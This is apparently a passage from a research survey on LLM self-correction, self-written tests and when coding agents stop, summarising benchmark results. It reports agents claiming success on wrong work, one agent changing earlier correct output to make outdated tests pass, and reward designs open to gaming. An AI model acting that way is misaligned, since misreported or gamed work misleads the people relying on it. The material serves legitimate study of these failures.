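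- Mystery Blocksworld, the same planning task with its terms disguised

In one arrangement, GPT-4 judged and criticised its own solutions for up to 15 rounds. In others, a program judged them without error.

| Task | One answer (%) | GPT-4 judges itself (%) | Oracle says only "wrong" (%) | Oracle, 15 fresh tries with no feedback (%) | Most common of 15 answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 28 | 6 |
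| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 40 | 14 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 68 | 42 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 9 | 4 |

Most of the gain came from having an oracle check the answers. GPT-4 did about as well when it received the same prompt repeatedly, without seeing its earlier failures, as when it saw them. Blocksworld is a partial exception, because telling the model its first error raised the success rate to 87%, compared with 72% for 25 fresh tries.

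When GPT-4 judged its own answers, its accuracy fell on three tasks, though on Game of 24 it fell by only two puzzles. The main fault was rejecting correct solutions, whereas the formula covers accepting wrong ones. GPT-4 accepted fewer than a fifth of wrong solutions on every task, but it rejected 96% of correct colourings and 97% of correct Mystery Blocksworld plans. It then kept revising until the rounds ran out, often ending with a worse answer. On graph colouring it accepted 6.5% of wrong solutions and only 4.2% of correct ones, so its approval was, if anything, a sign that the colouring was wrong.

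Self-judgment helped GPT-4 on Blocksworld, the task on which it rejected the fewest right answers, but less than the extended formula predicts. The error rates that Stechly and colleagues report would give about 75% accuracy with unlimited independent tries, but GPT-4 reached 55%. On Game of 24, the prediction is 29% and the result was 3%. As with the retry formula, these predictions are best treated as upper estimates because problems differ in difficulty.

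Majority voting can beat the first guess without a checker because it uses agreement between answers as evidence. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 76.7% with one answer to 88.2% when they took the most common of nine. Debate between copies of the model, using the same number of answers, reached only 83.0%. In Stechly and colleagues' experiment, voting barely helped. Voting picks the right answer only if that answer is more common than any single wrong one, which is likely when a model is right three quarters of the time and unlikely when it is right 5% of the time. The problems in that experiment also have many valid solutions, so the votes for right answers are split among them.

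### How much the real tests add for a coding agent

*Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (Rawal, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) includes a small experiment with Aider, an open-source coding agent. Aider wrote a program for each task without seeing any tests. The researchers then ran the benchmark's tests, gave Aider the logs and let it rewrite the program up to three times. The table shows how often the program was both correct and secure. In the "gradual" rows, the user's requirements arrived over three messages instead of one.

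| Model in Aider | Requirements | First program (%) | After one rewrite (%) | After up to three rewrites (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | At once | 67.2 | 94.7 | 98.9 |
| o3 | Gradual | 37.8 | 78.1 | 92.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | At once | 63.4 | 93.8 | 99.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gradual | 32.6 | 72.8 | 93.9 |
| GPT-4o | At once | 55.9 | 78.2 | 84.3 |
| GPT-4o | Gradual | 26.9 | 45.9 | 60.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | At once | 54.2 | 92.2 | 96.0 |
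| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gradual | 19.5 | 76.4 | 88.1 |

With gradual requirements, access to the tests nearly tripled Claude's success rate and more than quadrupled Gemini's. This is a bigger improvement than extra guesses alone would produce. If each of Gemini's tries had an independent 19.5% chance of success, one rewrite would have raised its success rate to about 35%, not 76.4%. The logs evidently gave the model a good deal of information about what was wrong. They may also have included expected outputs, since the final score seems to come from the same tests that produced the logs.

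The table measures what the oracle added, but Rawal and colleagues did not have Aider rewrite its programs without test results. Aider might have recovered part of the difference by rereading its own code.

### Whether newer models judge themselves better

The early results still shape how researchers describe the subject. *AhaPro* (2026), a benchmark built on rebus puzzles, cites Huang and colleagues for the claim that self-correction is unreliable without external feedback. The models Huang and colleagues tested are now several generations old.

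In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models and got more favourable results. Each model answered, then reviewed and revised its answer once, with no tools or hints. Average accuracy across the models improved on every benchmark.

Two of the benchmarks show why the average is hard to interpret. One consists of satisfiability (SAT) problems, in which the model has to find true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. Finding these values can be hard, but checking a proposed set is simple, if tedious. The other consists of expert-level multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), where the model has no comparably simple way to check its choice. "Spoiled" is the share of right first answers that became wrong, and "fixed" is the share of wrong first answers that became right.

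| Model | SAT accuracy (%) | SAT spoiled / fixed (%) | HLE accuracy (%) | HLE spoiled / fixed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 | 6 / 50 | 9.5 → 12.5 | 63 / 10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 0 / 74 | 11.0 → 13.5 | 77 / 12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 1 / 68 | 13.5 → 20.0 | 63 / 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 1 / 58 | 16.5 → 23.5 | 52 / 19 |
| Gemini Pro (3 Pro on SAT, 2.5 Pro on HLE) | 97.0 → 100 | 0 / 100 | 34.2 → 35.4 | 27 / 16 |

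On the SAT problems, the models kept nearly all their right answers and fixed at least half of the wrong ones, so they checked their own work fairly well. This looks like real progress from the earlier study, in which GPT-4 rejected almost every right solution to graph colouring problems, which are also easy to check.

On HLE, four of the five models abandoned more than half of their right answers. Their accuracy rose anyway, because wrong first answers outnumbered right ones by at least five to one, so fixing a small share of them made up for the losses. This pattern looks more like answering the question again than finding mistakes. Only two of the five HLE gains were statistically significant.

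The other benchmarks fit this division. On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, self-correction helped more on the tasks that two language-model judges rated as easier to verify (correlation 0.65). In Codenames, a word-association game with no clear right answer, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in about 99% of turns, which lowered its score.

A revised answer takes two or three calls to the model, but Stav and colleagues didn't compare revision with any other method that uses the same number of calls, such as a majority vote. This omission matters most for HLE, where the models showed little sign of recognising their right answers.

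Gemini Pro, the strongest model in the study, also gained little on most of the benchmarks. Stav and colleagues suggest that such a model may already correct itself while reasoning, before its first answer. If so, a test that asks for a second answer will understate how well reasoning models correct themselves, because first-answer accuracy will already include much of the correction.

### Training correction without an oracle at test time

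Developers can also use an oracle during training to teach a model to correct its answers without one. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for this called SCoRe. The model answers a problem, receives an instruction to correct any error, and answers again. The instruction is the same whether the first answer was right or wrong. During training, a checker used only for reward scores both answers.

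Rewarding the second answer didn't teach the model to correct its errors. Both answers became more accurate, but the second was no better than the first, because the model learned to give its best answer immediately and then repeat it. On the training problems, that strategy can earn as much reward as learning to correct errors. Kumar and colleagues call this "behaviour collapse".

SCoRe counters it in two stages:

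1. Training rewards only the second answer and penalises the model if its first answers drift away from those of the original model. The first answers therefore keep their mistakes, and the model has something to correct.
2. Training rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the second for any change in correctness.

If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the scores of the two answers, 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the bonus is

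$$b=\alpha\,(r_2-r_1)$$

The multiplier $\alpha$ is positive and ideally greater than 1. With $\alpha=2$, a model earns a total reward of 3 for correcting a wrong answer, 2 for giving two right answers, 0 for giving two wrong ones, and −1 for changing a right answer to a wrong one.

Taken literally, this bonus rewards a model more for a wrong answer followed by a right one than for two right answers, so the model could learn to get the first answer wrong on purpose. Kumar and colleagues' results show no sign of that, since first-answer accuracy was 60.0% both with and without the bonus. The table gives their results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on 500 competition problems from MATH.

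| Training | First answer (%) | Second answer (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 52.6 | 41.4 | −11.2 |
| Imitating its own successful corrections | 55.4 | 41.2 | −14.2 |
| Reinforcement learning on single answers | 61.8 | 59.4 | −2.4 |
| SCoRe without the first stage | 59.2 | 61.4 | +2.2 |
| SCoRe without the bonus | 60.0 | 62.6 | +2.6 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | +4.4 |

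The third row is the closest to ordinary RLVR. That training improved the first answer and greatly reduced the accuracy lost by revising it, but revising still lowered accuracy overall. Compared with that training, SCoRe scored 1.8 points lower on the first answer and 5 points higher on the second.

SCoRe mostly taught the model to leave right answers alone. When retrying, the untrained model spoiled right answers on 15.8% of the problems and fixed wrong ones on 4.6%. After SCoRe, those figures were 1.4% and 5.8%. The net effect of retrying improved by 15.6 points, from −11.2 to +4.4, and 14.4 of those points came from spoiling fewer right answers. The instruction probably made the untrained model look worse than it was, since the model was told that there might be an error "because of lack of understanding of the question".

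In programming, the model learned more about repairing its answers. Kumar and colleagues used SCoRe to train Gemini 1.0 Pro on MBPP, then tested it on HumanEval without showing it any tests. Its accuracy rose from 52.4% on the first program to 64.6% on the second, because it fixed wrong programs on 15.2% of the tasks and broke correct ones on 3.0%. They also trained a version to imitate pairs of wrong and right programs. That version was nearly as good as the SCoRe model at repairing programs written by another model, but revising its own programs lowered its accuracy by 1.8 points. A model that can repair another model's errors evidently won't necessarily notice its own.

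Unlike Stav and colleagues, Kumar and colleagues compared revision with voting using the same total number of answers. On MATH, a majority vote over 32 fresh answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points. When the model instead wrote 16 answers and revised each one once, the vote raised accuracy by 10.5 points. Revising answers therefore worked better than writing more fresh ones, at least for a model trained to revise.

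Kumar and colleagues trained for only one round of revision, so later rounds may help less. In SCoRe, the model always receives an instruction to look again after its first answer, and the episode always ends after its second. Because the model can leave its answer unchanged, it practices deciding whether an answer needs changing, but not whether to keep working.

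## Self-written tests as a substitute checker

A coding agent that has no tests can write its own. It works out what the program should return for a few inputs, runs the program on them and compares the results. If they match, it usually takes this to mean the program is correct and submits it. The term self-test covers any test an agent runs during its work, whether it wrote the test or found it in the repository.

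Suppose a shop wants to take 10% off orders of more than £100. The agent reads this as £100 or more, and writes:

```
def price(total):
    return total * 0.9 if total >= 100 else total

assert price(100) == 90
```

The test on the last line passes, but an order of exactly £100 should cost £100. The misreading produced both the code and the expected value, so running the test again can't expose it. If the agent had typed `>` by accident, the code would have been right, the test would have failed, and the agent would probably have changed the correct code to pass the test. The test would still catch a crash or a discount of the wrong size. In terms of the imperfect-checker formula, it accepts every program whose only error is this misreading.

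### Tests that inherit the code's mistakes

An agent that writes its tests after its code can also copy faults from the code into the tests. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, 2026) calls this "error propagation" and reports that fault detection was 14% when models wrote tests after faulty code, significantly lower than when they wrote the tests independently. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) gives an example in which a model wrote a test that required the faulty result when it saw a faulty program, and one that required the opposite when it saw the correct version.

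Writing tests from the specification avoids copying the code, but it doesn't correct the agent's own misreadings. Its benefit may also be limited. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), test suites corrected using the specification still caught at most about 30% of the faults in model-written programs, even when they included inputs that triggered those faults.

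When models work on whole repositories, many of the tests they write are wrong. *REAgent* (2026) counts tests as correct if they reproduce the reported bug, pass once the developers' fix is applied, and don't reject behaviour that was already right. Only 13% of the tests from a plain request met this standard, compared with 23% to 46% for the paper's more elaborate method. *REAgent* nevertheless argues that imperfect tests can improve repairs.

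### Whether the tests raise success

Whether tests can substitute for a missing checker depends on who writes them. *ExecCritic* compared the repairs an agent made without test feedback, with feedback from model-written tests, and with feedback from an oracle. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 issues from open-source Python projects, and SWE-bench Pro generally requires much larger changes.

| Repair agent and benchmark | No tests (%) | Its own model's tests (%) | GPT-5.6's tests (%) | Oracle (%) |
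|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, SWE-bench Verified | 81.5 | 85.7 | 85.7 | 89.7 |
| GPT-5.6, SWE-bench Pro | 61.6 | 62.3 | 62.3 | 73.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B, SWE-bench Verified | 61.2 | 57.3 | 65.3 | 69.4 |

GPT-5.6 got about half of the oracle's benefit from its own tests on the first benchmark and almost none on the second. Qwen did worse with its own tests than with no tests. The same Qwen repair agent improved when GPT-5.6 wrote the tests, so it could use good feedback but couldn't produce it. *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (2025) had already found a similar pattern on short programming exercises, where oracle tests brought clear gains and self-written ones sometimes lowered accuracy.

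In everyday use, the agent decides whether to write tests. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied six models on SWE-bench Verified and found no link between writing more tests and solving more issues. GPT-5.2 created test files on 2.4% of issues and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking created them on 97.6% and solved 63.4%.

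Differences between models could hide a benefit from writing tests, so the researchers also changed the instructions. They asked two models to write at least one new test file and told two others not to write any. "Switched" is the share of issues on which the model started or stopped writing test files as asked.

| Model | Instruction | Switched (%) | Issues solved, of 500 | 95% interval for the change (points) | Change in input tokens (%) |
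|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 93.2 | 359 → 359 | −2.8 to +2.8 | +9.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 36.8 | 371 → 366 | −3.4 to +1.4 | −3.7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write tests | 68.0 | 317 → 304 | −6.4 to +1.2 | −49.0 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Don't write tests | 74.6 | 300 → 291 | −5.8 to +2.2 | −32.9 |

None of the changes in success was statistically significant, but the intervals do not rule out a loss of about six points when a model stops writing tests. DeepSeek's results hint at such a loss: on the issues where it stopped writing tests, it lost 49 successes and gained 28. But DeepSeek's own behaviour determined which issues fell into this group, and each model attempted each issue only once per instruction, so the difference may not be due to the tests.

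The experiment also doesn't show what happens without self-tests, because agents told not to create test files could still run the project's existing tests or try out a line of code. Chen and colleagues measured only the value of new test files, which seems small for these models on this benchmark. Stopping two models from writing them cut input tokens by a third to a half.

Many of these files are only loosely tests. In files written for issues it went on to solve, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged about 5 assertions, which check a condition, and 20 print statements. A print statement doesn't specify an expected value, so the model has to judge whether the output is right. Prints outnumbered assertions for all five models that wrote enough files to compare. Over half of the assertions required one exact value, as in the discount example, so a model that misread the issue could easily write its mistake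 into them.

*ExecCritic* may have found a larger benefit for GPT-5.6 because it gives test writing and repair to separate agents. Its baseline also had no test feedback, whereas the agents in the other study could check their work in both conditions.

### What a passing run is worth

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) examines how much an agent's own passing tests reveal about whether its work is correct. The benchmark contains 280 chains of 20 programming requests, drawn from the histories of 140 Python projects. The agent starts each request in a new conversation, working on the code left by the previous request. It can run whatever it likes and submits when it believes the request is finished. Hidden tests then grade the work, but the agent never learns the result. A submission that fails the hidden tests for its own request is called a "silent miss".

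The ten models completed between 66% and 84% of individual requests, but only 51% of chains on average. A chain counts as complete if the final code passes every hidden test. Claude Opus 5.5 completed the most chains at 66.7%, GPT-6 Astra completed 53.2%, and Claude Opus 4.8 completed the fewest at 39.2%.

To examine self-tests more closely, the researchers took 300 silent misses and 300 accepted submissions from earlier runs of five models. In those runs, a single conversation continued through the whole chain, which ended at the first failure. The researchers used fixed text-matching rules to classify what the agent did before submitting.

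| Behaviour before submission | Silent misses (%) | Accepted submissions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ran tests | 99.7 | 98.7 |
| Ran the repository's test suite | 85.0 | 80.0 |
| Wrote a test file | 21.7 | 10.0 |
| Last test run passed | 78.0 | 73.0 |
| Last test run passed, then claimed success | 61.3 | 49.7 |

The 61.3% figure depends somewhat on how one writes the rules, since an independent re-implementation got 56.3%. More importantly, a passing last run was at least as common among misses as among accepted submissions, so it gave little reason to trust the work.

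The five models differed widely in how often they followed a passing run with a claim of success. Among silent misses, the rate was about 77% for GPT-6 Astra and GLM-5.2, 67% for Kimi K3, 47% for Claude Fable 5 and 40% for GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6's last run had passed in 95% of its misses, but it often submitted without any closing claim, so its lower rate doesn't show that it was more cautious about its tests.

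A larger count covers 55,487 submissions from the ten models in the main benchmark. Overall, 8.6% of submissions failed. The rate was 8.3% for those that followed a passing run, which accounted for 59% of the failures. This implies a rate of about 9% for the rest. Most submissions were therefore correct, and those that followed a passing self-test were only slightly more likely to be.

Self-tests could still have helped earlier in the work, since an agent may have found and fixed several mistakes before its last run. Agents ran tests before 97% of submissions, so there is almost no untested work for comparison. Harder requests may also have prompted more testing, which would explain why agents wrote test files more often before misses.

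Cuadron and Gupta conclude that agents test what they wrote instead of what the user asked for. That fits the discount example, but it can't explain all the misses. In 93 of the 184 cases where an agent claimed success after a passing test run, the tests were the repository's own suite. A project's existing tests mostly cover what the program did before the request, so they can pass while the new behaviour is wrong.

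Tests can also be out of date. In one chain of requests, Claude Fable 5 was asked early on to add a function that writes out a name with no colon after it, but two of the project's old tests still expected a colon there. Two requests later, in a new conversation, the agent was asked only to add a function for lists. It ran the test suite, saw the two failures, and added a colon to the earlier function's output to make the tests pass, which broke the behaviour requested earlier.

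Sometimes the agent had direct evidence of the fault. In at least 43 of the 300 misses (14.3%), the agent's own output named a test that later failed in grading, and the last mention of that test still showed it failing. The true number may be higher, because agents often print only a summary of the results.

Some misses may be the fault of the hidden tests. A judge model rechecked 1,733 of the 4,787 failures in the main runs and attributed 795 to hidden tests that were stricter than the written request or conflicted with it. An agent can't reliably write a test for a requirement it never received. But another model or another attempt had passed nearly all of the rechecked requests.

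Asking another agent to review the work doesn't replace the missing checker either. When the ten models judged finished implementations, half of which were wrong, they were right 53% of the time. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong ones, while the GPT models rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. But after an outside message saying only that verification had failed, the five models in the self-test sample repaired 29% to 45% of their misses in one round.

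### Training the tester along with the coder

If weak tests are the problem, training might improve them. The training would have to reward correct tests, because a model rewarded whenever its code passes its own tests could write tests that match the code's wrong behaviour, or tests that accept anything.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, describe a method called CURE that prevents this with ground-truth tests. One model writes 16 programs and 16 tests for each problem. The ground-truth tests determine which programs are right, and the method scores each new test by how well it separates the right programs from the wrong ones. If $W$ programs are wrong and $w$ of them pass the test, the reward is

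$$R=\begin{cases}W-w & \text{if every right program passes}\\ -w & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The simpler reward gives 1 to any test that all the correct programs pass. The example below shows how three tests might score with two correct programs and six incorrect ones.

| Test | Right programs that pass | Wrong programs that pass | Simpler reward | CURE reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and demanding | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
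| Correct but trivial | 2 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Built on a common misreading | 0 | 4 | 0 | −4 |

CURE penalises a test built on a misreading because such a test rejects correct programs and accepts wrong ones. It gives no credit for a trivial test. In an experiment, wrong programs passed 42.2% of the correct tests and 14.7% of the incorrect ones under a simpler reward, compared with 36.5% and 9.1% under CURE's reward.

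After training, the model can choose among its programs by running all of them on all of its tests and taking the one that passes most. Wang and colleagues show when this works. Let $p_u$ be the share of tests that are correct, $p_{01}$ the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test, and $p_{00}$ the chance that it passes an incorrect one. If right programs pass every correct test and fail every incorrect one, a right program's average lead per test is

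$$\mu=p_u(1-p_{01})-(1-p_u)p_{00}$$

Suppose half the tests are correct, and wrong programs pass 40% of the correct tests. If wrong programs also pass 15% of the incorrect tests, $\mu$ is about +0.23, and adding tests makes the choice more reliable. If a shared misreading raises that 15% to 90%, $\mu$ is −0.15, and adding tests makes the model more likely to choose a wrong program.

The next table averages the results over five programming benchmarks. The models had no ground-truth tests to consult when choosing a program.

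| Model | Correct tests (%) | Single program right (%) | Program chosen by own tests right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 27.3 → 60.0 | 30.2 → 34.5 | 36.5 → 45.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 40.2 → 82.9 | 35.8 → 42.1 | 45.2 → 53.8 |
| Qwen3 4B (reasoning model) | 52.4 → 78.5 | 63.4 → 64.9 | 69.0 → 70.8 |

The gain therefore lasts without the ground-truth tests, but its size depends on the model. Choosing answers with its own tests improved the 7B model's score by 6.3 points before training and 11.3 after. For the reasoning model, the gain barely changed, from 5.6 to 5.9 points, although far more of its tests were correct after training.

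CURE's models pick from finished programs. *ReVeal* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a model to write a program, write tests for it, read the results and revise. During training, the system runs only the tests that a known correct solution passes. The model also receives a reward equal to the share of its tests that the solution passes.

That reward alone would favour trivial tests, so the method also rewards each round of testing for any improvement in the next program. It doesn't reward the program for the tests that follow, because the model could then earn more by writing trivial code that is easy to test.

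The share of the model's self-written tests that were correct rose from about 50% to nearly 90% during training. At test time no correct solution is available, so the system treats every self-written test as valid. On LiveCodeBench, accuracy rose from 36.9% for the first program to 39.5% by turn 3 and 42.4% by turn 19, though training had allowed only three turns. The model fixed 10.6% of its wrong programs and broke 0.2% of its correct ones. A model trained to write a single program scored 36.5%, so nearly all of the advantage came from testing and revising, which also used more computation.

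Jin and colleagues also trained a version that was rewarded only for its final program. Its final program kept improving, but its first program became less accurate late in training. One would expect this decline when training rewards eventual success, and rewarding each turn separately avoided it.

Both methods need trusted answers during training, and both studies used self-contained problems with well-defined outputs, which are easier to test than requests in a repository. Wang and colleagues found that their trained 4B model could then write the tests used to reward a 14B model, with gains comparable to those from ground-truth tests. But the 4B model had learned from ground-truth tests, and the 14B model's training run lasted only 150 steps. A longer run would give the 14B model more chances to learn mistakes that the 4B model's tests don't catch.

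## How coding agents decide to stop when tests can be run

Coding agents often keep working after their first passing test, which suggests that training on checkable tasks does not simply teach them to work until a test passes. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) found that the open model Qwen3.6-27B issues 18 more commands after its first passing self-test. Most of these run further tests, write new test scripts or clean up. In 80–87% of such runs, the model submits the patch it already had.

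Those figures come from mini-SWE-agent, a minimal agent framework (the software that passes a model's commands to a computer and returns the output). The researchers also ran the model in SWE-agent, which adds a file viewer, an editor and a review step before submission. In SWE-agent, 66% of a run's cost came after the first passing self-test, compared with 42% in mini-SWE-agent.

### Scoring patches that the agent never submitted

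A benchmark normally scores only the final patch, so it can't show whether the extra work was useful. Yang and colleagues reconstructed what happened in about 6,000 runs by eight open models on issues from SWE-bench Verified:

1. They replayed each run's recorded commands without calling the model, and saved the patch after every command. In newer runs, they saved the patches as the agent worked.
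2. They scored each distinct patch with hidden tests.
3. They added up the cost of the tokens the model had used by each command. In the main results, a cached input token costs a tenth as much as an uncached one, and an output token costs four times as much.

Researchers could use these records to calculate what a stopping rule would have submitted and how much it would have saved. They wouldn't need new runs, because a rule that only ends a run can't affect anything the agent did earlier. Comparing the outcomes with and without the rule on the same run also removes most of the random variation. Detecting a two-point change in success rate this way takes 56 tasks, while using separate runs takes 1,184, more than SWE-bench Verified contains.

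The final patches matched the originals in all but three of 4,012 runs, though this doesn't verify every intermediate patch. A larger limitation is that Yang and colleagues turned off the models' thinking mode where they could, and models that reason at length before each command may stop differently.

### What the extra work achieves

Continuing after a passing self-test is reasonable in principle, because the hidden tests failed in about 30% of the runs where one occurred. Even when Qwen3.6-27B had run the file or module that holds the hidden tests, 28% of its patches were wrong. (The benchmark adds its own version of those tests only at grading.)

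But the extra work in mini-SWE-agent rarely found the faults. Out of every 100 runs with a passing self-test, 25 to 34 had a wrong patch when the test passed, and the agent later fixed only 2 to 6 of them. In the other wrong runs, it kept testing and still submitted a patch that didn't work, so it both checked too much and relied too much on its checks.

The extra work was more useful in SWE-agent. Between the first passing self-test and the end of the run, 24 wrong patches became right and only 3 right ones became wrong.

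### Rules that stop sooner

Yang and colleagues tested two simple stopping rules that don't use the hidden tests. "First pass" submits the patch as soon as a self-test passes. "Twice passed" submits the patch when a self-test passes and the previous passing self-test was on the same patch.

For comparison, they calculated how much a rule with perfect hindsight could save. This rule uses the hidden tests to find the first passing self-test where the patch is correct, and stops there. If there is no such point, it stops where the cost is lowest, either at a passing self-test or at the original end. It therefore never solves fewer issues than the full run. The table shows the cost each rule saves, followed by the change in the percentage of issues solved.

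| Model and framework | First pass | Twice passed | Hindsight saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, SWE-agent | 59.9%, −5.4 points | 54.2%, −2.8 points | 57% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, mini-SWE-agent | 24–31%, as low as −3.9 points | 22.8%, −1.0 point | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent | 19.0%, +1.7 points | 13.5%, +0.9 points | 17–19% |

The twice-passed result for Qwen3.6-27B in mini-SWE-agent comes from a replication on 386 new runs. Before analysing them, the researchers had decided that the 95% confidence interval for the change in success must not extend below −2 points. It did, so the test did not establish non-inferiority, meaning that a loss of more than two points remains possible. (They kept their plans in dated internal records, not a public registry.)

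An earlier analysis of the same runs had passed this test, with an estimated change of zero. But its scoring left out edits the agent had already staged in Git, so some finished patches appeared empty. Correcting the scoring lowered the estimate to −1.0.

Neither rule helped Qwen3-Coder, the Gemma 4 models or GLM-4.7-Flash much. A recognised self-test passed in at most 6% of each model's runs. Qwen3-Coder mostly checked its work with its own scripts, which the rules didn't count. When Yang and colleagues did count a script that ran without errors, the two rules lowered Qwen3.6-27B's success rate by 8.7 and 5.7 points, so a clean script run is apparently weaker evidence than a passing repository test.

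A stopping rule with hindsight could save much more if it could stop a run after any command, not just after a passing self-test. For Qwen3.6-27B in mini-SWE-agent, it would save 75%. Of this, 39 percentage points come from stopping successful runs as soon as the patch is correct, often before any test has passed. The other 36 come from abandoning the 30% of runs that never succeed.

Recognising those hopeless runs early is difficult. *AgentStop* (2026) trains a predictor to do this and tests it on Qwen3-Coder. Given one failing run and one successful run, the predictor correctly picks the one more likely to fail 60–70% of the time in the first ten steps, compared with 50% for guessing. Even so, using it to stop runs at the fifth step could cut wasted energy by 18–19% while reducing the agent's usefulness by less than 5%.

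### Why stopping costs more in one framework

When a rule submits the current patch, it can change the result only if the agent would have altered that patch later. Yang and colleagues use this fact to break the change in success, $\Delta Q$, into three factors:

$$\Delta Q=-r\cdot u\cdot\delta$$

Here $r$ is the share of runs in which the rule fires, and $u$ is the share of those runs in which the agent's final patch differs from the one the rule would submit. The net repair per change, $\delta$, is the share of these changed patches that went from wrong to right, minus the share that went from right to wrong.

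For Qwen3.6-27B in SWE-agent under the twice-passed rule, $r=0.88$, $u=0.40$ and $\delta=0.08$. In 386 runs, the rule fires in about 340, and the agent would later have changed its patch in about 136 of them. Those changes would have produced about 11 more successes than failures. Losing 11 successes in 386 runs is a drop of 2.8 points, as the formula gives:

$$\Delta Q=-0.88\times0.40\times0.08\approx-0.028$$

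In mini-SWE-agent the net repair is similar, at 0.07, but the agent changes its patch in only 10% of the stopped runs, and the loss is 0.3 points. This figure includes the runs used to design the rule, so the replication's 1.0 is a fairer estimate. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference between the frameworks to how often the patch changes. Their figures also imply that the rule fires only about half as often in mini-SWE-agent, which explains part of the difference.

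For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, $\delta$ is −0.18. Its later changes break more patches than they repair, so stopping early improves its success rate. A developer can measure $r$ and $u$ from an agent's ordinary runs, but needs hidden tests to find $\delta$. Yang and colleagues tried to predict one agent's loss from the average $\delta$ of the others. Their predictions were not significantly better than simpler ones and failed for DeepSeek because its $\delta$ has the opposite sign.

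An operator can also wait for more than two passes. If $C_j$ and $Q_j$ are the average cost and success rate when every run stops at its $j$-th pass on one patch, the price of each extra solved issue is

$$\lambda_j=\frac{C_{j+1}-C_j}{Q_{j+1}-Q_j}$$

In SWE-agent, this price was equivalent to 0.8 to 8.4 million input tokens for each extra pass up to the fourth. Stopping at the fourth pass still saved about a third of the cost, and the success rate fell by no more than 0.6 points on either set of tasks. In mini-SWE-agent, waiting beyond the first pass was rarely worth the cost, though it was on one set of tasks when a solved issue was valuable enough.

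### Whether the agent knows it has finished

The mini-SWE-agent prompt includes an instruction to test edge cases before submitting, which might explain the extra checks. Yang and colleagues replaced it with an instruction to submit once the fix worked and the relevant tests passed. Runs became only about one step shorter and cost 8.4% less.

When Qwen3.6-27B first passed a self-test, they also asked it whether it would submit now. It said yes in only 6–7% of 439 cases. Yet when it carried on, the hidden tests show that it already had a correct patch 61–72% of the time. The model mostly issued its next checking command instead of answering, so the low rate of yes answers may reflect habit more than any judgment about the patch.

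Habit is only part of the explanation. A fresh copy of the model, given only the issue, the patch and the passing test's command and output, still chose to continue on 160 of 272 correct patches. Some caution is sensible when a substantial share of patches with passing tests are wrong, but neither the original model nor the fresh copy reliably identified the patches that were ready.

Training the model to stop worked better than asking it to. In "stop distillation", Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on its own runs from 115 tasks. They cut 215 runs at the point where the twice-passed rule would have stopped them, and trained the model to submit there. They also used 896 examples from earlier points to train it to continue as it originally had. The labels depended only on test results the model had seen.

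The researchers repeated the training with six random seeds and tested each model on 256 other tasks without an external stopping rule. On average, the training cut costs by 30.0% and lowered success by 1.2 points, though the change in success ranged from −3.1 to +1.2 points across seeds. Again, the results didn't establish that the loss was under two points.

Three controls show that the saving depended on where the training examples told the model to stop:

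- Fine-tuning on the same runs without any stop examples saved nothing, and costs rose by 9.0%.
- With stop examples at random earlier commands, the model learned to give up and solved only 2.2% of issues.
- When the researchers took the timing of each stop from another run, so that it didn't coincide with a passing test, the model solved 14.6 points fewer issues than the properly trained one.

The trained model didn't learn the rule perfectly. It also submitted without any passing test more often than before, so some of the saving came from less checking. In SWE-agent, the same training cut costs by 56.9% but lowered success by 3.2 points. Using hidden tests to choose the stopping points increased the loss to 4.5 points. Those stopping points depend on test results that the model doesn't have when it must decide whether to stop.

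With a few hundred examples, stop distillation can change when a model stops, but this doesn't show how the model acquired its original habits. Yang and colleagues didn't compare models before and after RLVR. Rewarding only success could plausibly encourage over-checking, because an extra test doesn't lower the reward and occasionally leads to a repair. But training can't be the only cause, since the same model behaved very differently in the two frameworks.

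### Extra checking by closed models

In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) applied a similar method to two closed models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. They counted the steps each agent took after its patch first passed the hidden tests. The table gives medians for SWE-bench Verified, with all the models working in the OpenHands framework.

| Model | Step with first correct patch | Further steps before stopping | Share of run after correct patch (%) |
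|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 9 | 10 | 54 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 9 | 6 | 36 |
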